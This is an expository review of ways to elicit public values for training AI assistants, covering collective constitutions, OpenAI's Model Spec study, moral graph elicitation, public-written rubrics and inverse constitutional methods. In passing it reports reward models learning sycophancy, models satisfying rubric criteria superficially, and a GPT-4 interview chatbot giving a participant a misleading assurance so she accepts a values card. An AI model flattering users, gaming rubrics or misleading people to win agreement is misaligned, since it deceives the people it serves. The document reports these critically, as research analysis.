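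Anthropic's researchers chose the original principles themselves. For Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment published in full in 2024, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose principles through Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. The organisers turned statements with broad support into a list of principles, and Anthropic trained a model on it. This model showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on the company's own list, and did about as well on language and mathematics.

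A statement can win broad support because it is vague. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* lists some that did well in the Anthropic experiment, including "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing". Few people would vote against the second, but a feedback model can apply it only by using its own standard of what is right. Another statement, that the AI should not give advice, would rule out both café replies.

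Both companies now use much longer documents. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that explains the reasons for its principles, and said that Claude uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a mixture of background values and explicit rules that the company uses in training, evaluation and governance. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that its models followed the Spec significantly better than its best system from May 2024. It credited most of the improvement to better training, but said policy changes may explain some of it.

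### From a verdict to a value

Moral graph elicitation starts from the idea that people can describe their values more precisely if somebody helps them. The method, which Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman proposed in 2024, has six steps:

1. A participant picks a difficult request and says what ChatGPT should consider when answering it. In the trial, the options were a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old refuses to do homework, and a user asking which weapons rioters carried at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.
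2. A chatbot based on GPT-4 asks what the participant pays attention to when making a similar choice. If she answers with a slogan, it asks about a decision in her own life or about someone she admires.
3. The chatbot leaves out considerations that are only a means to something else and writes the rest on a "values card", which she can correct.
4. Software checks whether an earlier participant's card expresses the same value. If so, she sees that card and says whether it represents her.
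5. GPT-4 writes a story about someone who used to choose by one value and now chooses by another. Other participants say whether this person became wiser.
6. If most of them say yes, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second and record the context in which it applies.

Here, the second value is "wiser" if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the first in that context. This may be because it makes clear what was important about the first, or because it balances the first against another concern.

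The café owner might begin with "be honest". If asked what she notices when a friend shows her a risky plan, she could mention "downsides my friend has overlooked" and "signs that she still feels free to change her mind". A feedback model can check a reply against these criteria more easily than against "be honest". They also preserve some of the reasons that a preference label leaves out.

### A graph with three values

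The trial's request about homework gives a small example. Participants thought that moving from *instilling discipline* to *igniting curiosity* was a gain in wisdom when motivation was the problem. Both values aim at a sense of achievement, and curiosity seemed a better way to get there. Participants did not think *igniting curiosity* was wiser than *fostering a healthy family environment*, or the reverse. Someone who moved between those two would be changing what she cared about rather than coming to understand it better.

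To find the best value for each context, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, an algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other values, especially from values that score highly themselves. With PageRank's usual settings, and these three values as the whole graph for one context, the scores would be:

| Value | Arrows leading to it | Score |
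|---|---|---|
| Igniting curiosity | 1 | 0.48 |
| Instilling discipline | 0 | 0.26 |
| Fostering a healthy family environment | 0 | 0.26 |

If participants then judged a fourth value, such as *finding out what the boy is avoiding*, to be wiser than curiosity, the new value would score 0.40 and curiosity would fall to 0.29. Each has one arrow leading to it, so a simple count would rank them equally, but the judgement that curiosity is wiser than discipline also raises the new value's score.

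In the first set of scores, curiosity gets almost twice the score of a healthy family environment because participants found it wiser than some other value, even though they found it no wiser than a healthy family environment. An assistant that always follows the highest score would therefore rank values even when the graph leaves them unranked. To respect the participants' judgement, a developer would have to check whether a path of arrows connects the top two values before choosing between them.

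### What 500 participants made of it

The researchers recruited 500 people through Prolific to match the American population in age, sex and politics. The median participant finished in 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a values card. The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. Afterwards, 89.1% said the process had represented them well, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for other participants.

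Some of the other results are open to more than one explanation:

| Result | The researchers' explanation | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 89% thought their value had a fair place in the graph. | People accept the outcome even when their own value does not win. | They saw only their own value and two of its neighbours, not how a model would behave. |
| Participants chose cards written for other requests as often as cards written for their own (38.3% and 38.2%). | The values apply to new situations. | The cards are so general that they fit almost any request. |
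| The most common value among people who had considered an abortion rose to the top for that request. | The graph finds expertise without anyone selecting experts. | This is one value on one request, and it might not happen elsewhere. |

The researchers also ran two Polis exercises with 300 people each, and participants rated the moral graph higher than Polis on every question about legitimacy. But people may enjoy a personal interview more than voting on statements, which could raise their ratings regardless of the quality of the result.

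OpenAI funded the trial, which the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* calls the first run of "democratic fine-tuning". The 2024 paper proposes that a developer identify the context of each request, look up the highest-ranked value and have annotators or a model rate responses against it. The developer would still train on labels, but would know which value each label was supposed to reflect. The paper does not test a model trained on the graph.

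### Giving values a structure

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) develop this approach into what they call "thick models of value". They criticise both preference rankings and written principles that do not specify what counts as a value or how values relate to each other. If a student asks a model for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction "be helpful" could justify supplying them so that she passes, refusing so that she learns, or explaining the concepts without giving the answers. Adding "but be safe" after something goes wrong may solve one problem and cause others that nobody can predict.

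They compare a thick model to a grammar, which restricts how people form sentences but not what they say. It could restrict values in four ways:

- It could limit what a value is about, for example by excluding wealth if a person wants it only for what it buys.
- It could require a link to real practice, such as a situation in which somebody chose by the value.
- It could test whether the value serves a purpose, such as helping people cooperate.
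- It could require each new value to improve on an earlier one, for example by correcting an omission.

Moral graph elicitation uses the first, second and fourth. For the café owner, a thick model might record that she values honesty because it lets a friend decide for herself. An assistant could then infer that it should explain the rent without pressing her to abandon the lease.

Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical. A structure also cannot remove the need for interpretation, because a values card is text, and some model has to judge whether a reply leaves the café owner free to change her mind. The card makes that judgement narrower than "be helpful" does, and gives people something specific to dispute.

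### Comparing the public with the Model Spec

A developer can check whether the public agrees with its existing principles instead of writing new ones. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants ranked four responses to each of up to 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree, and explained their choices. They didn't read the Model Spec. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same responses according to the Spec.

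People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility and fairness, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% agreement depends on the model that ranked the responses as well as on the Spec. OpenAI points out that the Spec leaves a lot open to interpretation, so another model could rank the responses differently. OpenAI had also trained the ranking model on human preference data, which may have brought its rankings closer to people's. Having the same model rank the responses without the Spec would show how much the Spec contributed.

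OpenAI looked for improvements to the Spec in two ways. In the first, a reasoning model studied the disagreements, proposed new wording and kept the changes that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The automated method missed that people would want the assistant to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. The researcher noticed this, but no researcher could read the reasons of millions of people.

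After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant. OpenAI notes that participants judged each request in isolation, without considering risks such as large-scale political manipulation. In Coyne's terms, participants provided evidence about public opinion, but OpenAI kept the authority to decide.

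### Rubrics written by the public

The same study asked participants what a good response should do. For each request, they rated six prepared criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this") and could add their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents the results as a dataset of 986 requests with about 15,000 criteria.

The full version keeps criteria that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid religious commentary unless asked, and another is to explain the Islamic context. The shorter "core" version keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per request, which language models help select and reword. It omits both of the conflicting criteria in this example. The researchers warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

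In the full version, a response earns points for each criterion it meets:

points = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

Suppose 16 people give the criterion "mention the rent" an average rating of 5. That criterion is worth 5 × 2 = 10 points. Another participant adds "praise her courage" and rates it 10. Nobody else sees criteria that participants add, so this one is worth 10 × 1 = 10 points. The formula is meant to give more weight to criteria that more people rated, but one participant's high rating can still count as much as moderate ratings from sixteen people.

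To test the rubrics, Hitzig and colleagues had 685 of the original participants and 297 new people rank new responses to 140 of the requests. When two responses had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, versus 50% by chance. The rubrics matched the crowd's combined ranking better, on about 75% of pairs, probably because averaging removes some of the differences between individuals. On the original responses, the match was only 61% for the full version and 58% for the core, but the two sets of responses differ too much to compare directly.

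A rubric with this accuracy is a weak substitute for asking each person, but people can inspect it. In one example, a parent wants help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One GPT-5 model scored lower than another partly because it did not encourage the parent to express unconditional love. Someone who thinks an assistant should not encourage this can delete the criterion and recalculate the scores. They could not do so with an ordinary preference label, which doesn't show the criteria behind it.

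Hitzig and colleagues warn that a model trained on such scores could learn to satisfy each criterion superficially, with long answers that read like checklists. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) proposes updating the rubric during training. A language model compares a response from the model in training with one from a control model, looks for new criteria and adds them to the rubric. This could catch bad habits that the people who wrote the rubric did not foresee, but a language model would then be writing some of the public's rubric.

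### Building a personal evaluator through dialogue

A developer who wants to serve one person doesn't need to reconcile that person's values with everyone else's. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) used dialogue to build a separate evaluator for each participant. In their main study, 21 people watched agents collect apples on a small grid divided into orchards with different owners, and taught the system what they considered respectful behaviour.

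The system first showed each participant a varied set of examples and asked what was respectful or disrespectful about them. A language model guessed which features mattered to her and suggested others she might have overlooked. She responded to these suggestions and could change her mind. The system then looked for the example it was least sure about, using

uncertainty = 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|

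If the model gave one example a 55% chance of being respectful and another a 95% chance, their uncertainties would be 0.9 and 0.1, so its question would be about the first. Finally, the language model used the whole conversation to judge new examples on her behalf.

In this study and a smaller one, in which nine people judged moral dilemmas for a self-driving car, the evaluators were 9–12% more accurate than similar ones built without the reflective dialogue. Participants disagreed widely, so a single evaluator would have served many of them poorly.

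However, participants labelled the test examples after the dialogue. If the dialogue persuaded someone to care about a feature she had ignored, her labels would match the evaluator better because her standard had changed. That could be a benefit, since the dialogue is supposed to help people form considered preferences. To distinguish reflection from persuasion, Blair and colleagues could ask for labels before the dialogue and again a month later. The researchers also did not test the evaluators by training agents with them, according to *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (2024), an account of the same system.

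### Working backwards from labels to principles

A developer who already has a large set of labels can search for principles that would explain them. Arduin Findeis and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2024, called Inverse Constitutional AI. A language model reads pairs of responses and suggests principles that might explain each choice. The method groups similar suggestions, tests how well each one predicts the labels and keeps the best. If a model following the resulting list can reproduce most of the labels, the list is a readable summary of the dataset.

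A developer can do the same with a reward model. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method from OpenAI that uses reinforcement learning to turn a reward model into a readable rubric. The aim is to expose unintended habits such as sycophancy, which reward models can pick up from noisy labels.

A principle that predicts people's choices may be one they would reject. Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs of business advice, and a developer tests three principles:

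| Principle | Labels it predicts | Would annotators endorse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the longer reply | 72 | Probably not |
| Choose the reply that praises the user more | 66 | Probably not |
| Choose the reply with more useful facts | 64 | Probably |

As in PRISM, raters may prefer longer replies because they contain more facts or look thorough, and neither reason would justify telling an assistant to write at length for its own sake. Different lists of principles can also fit the same labels equally well, just as different combinations of wants and mistakes can explain the same choices.

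Inverse methods are therefore more useful for checking a dataset than for deciding how an assistant should behave. If "praise the user" appears near the top of the list, the developer knows to look for flattery. To find out whether people endorse a principle, the developer has to show it to them with examples of the behavior it would lead to, including cases where it conflicts with another principle they accept.

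### Who decides what a principle means

Vague principles give a lot of power to whoever interprets them. For example, the public might approve a company's published principle "be supportive", but the company's feedback model would still determine whether a supportive reply mentions practical concerns such as rent.

Defenders of written principles can reply that human annotators also interpret guidelines, in ways that nobody can easily see. A developer can at least give a feedback model the same pair of responses repeatedly, change one word of the principle and observe the effect. Adding examples to a principle can also narrow its meaning, as precedents do in law. Klingefjord and colleagues object that somebody then has to choose the experts who decide the example cases.

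To test how much a principle leaves open to interpretation, the developer could have several models and several people apply it to the same 100 pairs. If they agree on 95 pairs for "mention serious financial risks" but only 65 for "be supportive", the second principle leaves far more to the interpreter's judgment. People need to take part because models trained on similar data may share a misunderstanding.

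### Ideals that people do not act on

People can sincerely state a principle that has little influence on their choices, as the weak link between stated priorities and ratings in PRISM suggests. The moral graph interview is meant to avoid this by asking about real decisions, but it relies on the participant's account of them.

Klingefjord and colleagues publish one interview in full, with a Christian woman who opposes abortion. When asked about a difficult decision, she recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant, and said she would have had an abortion. She had since matured in her faith and changed her mind. Her values card was about adhering to religious beliefs, although her example was a time when she would have acted against them.

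This may still be good evidence of a value, because people often learn what matters to them from decisions they regret. But it does not show that she now acts on it. An interviewer could ask for a recent case in which she gave something up to follow the value. For an assistant, the distinction may matter less, since someone who sometimes ignores her principles may want an assistant that follows them.

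### Interviews that lead the participant

The same interview shows how a chatbot can push someone towards an answer. The woman objected that her card would encourage Muslims and Buddhists to follow religions she considers false. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and would not guide conversations with everyone. When she objected again, it asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT. She then accepted the card, but "only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot submitted it. But the trial was meant to combine participants' values into a shared guide for a model, so the assurance that led her to agree was misleading.

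The stories about wisdom may also lead participants toward a particular answer. In the homework example, the narrator tries to live by discipline, feels exhausted, then discovers that she learns much more when she is curious. Most readers probably wouldn't think she had become less wise. GPT-4 writes each story to make the change seem like a plausible improvement, so the near-absence of cycles in the graph could partly reflect consistency in GPT-4's value judgments. The researchers acknowledge this risk and suggest using accounts of real changes instead. They could also test for it by writing an equally persuasive story in the opposite direction, about someone whose curiosity never led to anything until she learned discipline.

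People may be too willing to believe that an AI system understands them. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people exchanged messages with a chatbot for a month, then examined what a language model had inferred about their values. Thirteen were convinced by the end that AI can understand human values. But the model's predictions only moderately matched participants' answers to a standard questionnaire, and it systematically overestimated how much they valued independence and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Yun and colleagues also warn that people can rely too heavily on the model's explanations of its inferences.

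In the moral graph trial, participants who expressed themselves in slogans were as satisfied with their cards as everyone else. The researchers take this as a sign that the interviews revealed the values behind the slogans. Participants whose value seemed to match an earlier card saw that card instead of a new one, and 95% of participants said the final version represented them well. Either the matching was very accurate, or people readily accept a sympathetic description of themselves. Showing some participants a card that expresses a different value would help distinguish these explanations. If most of them accepted that card too, their approval would be poor evidence that the interview had revealed what they care about.
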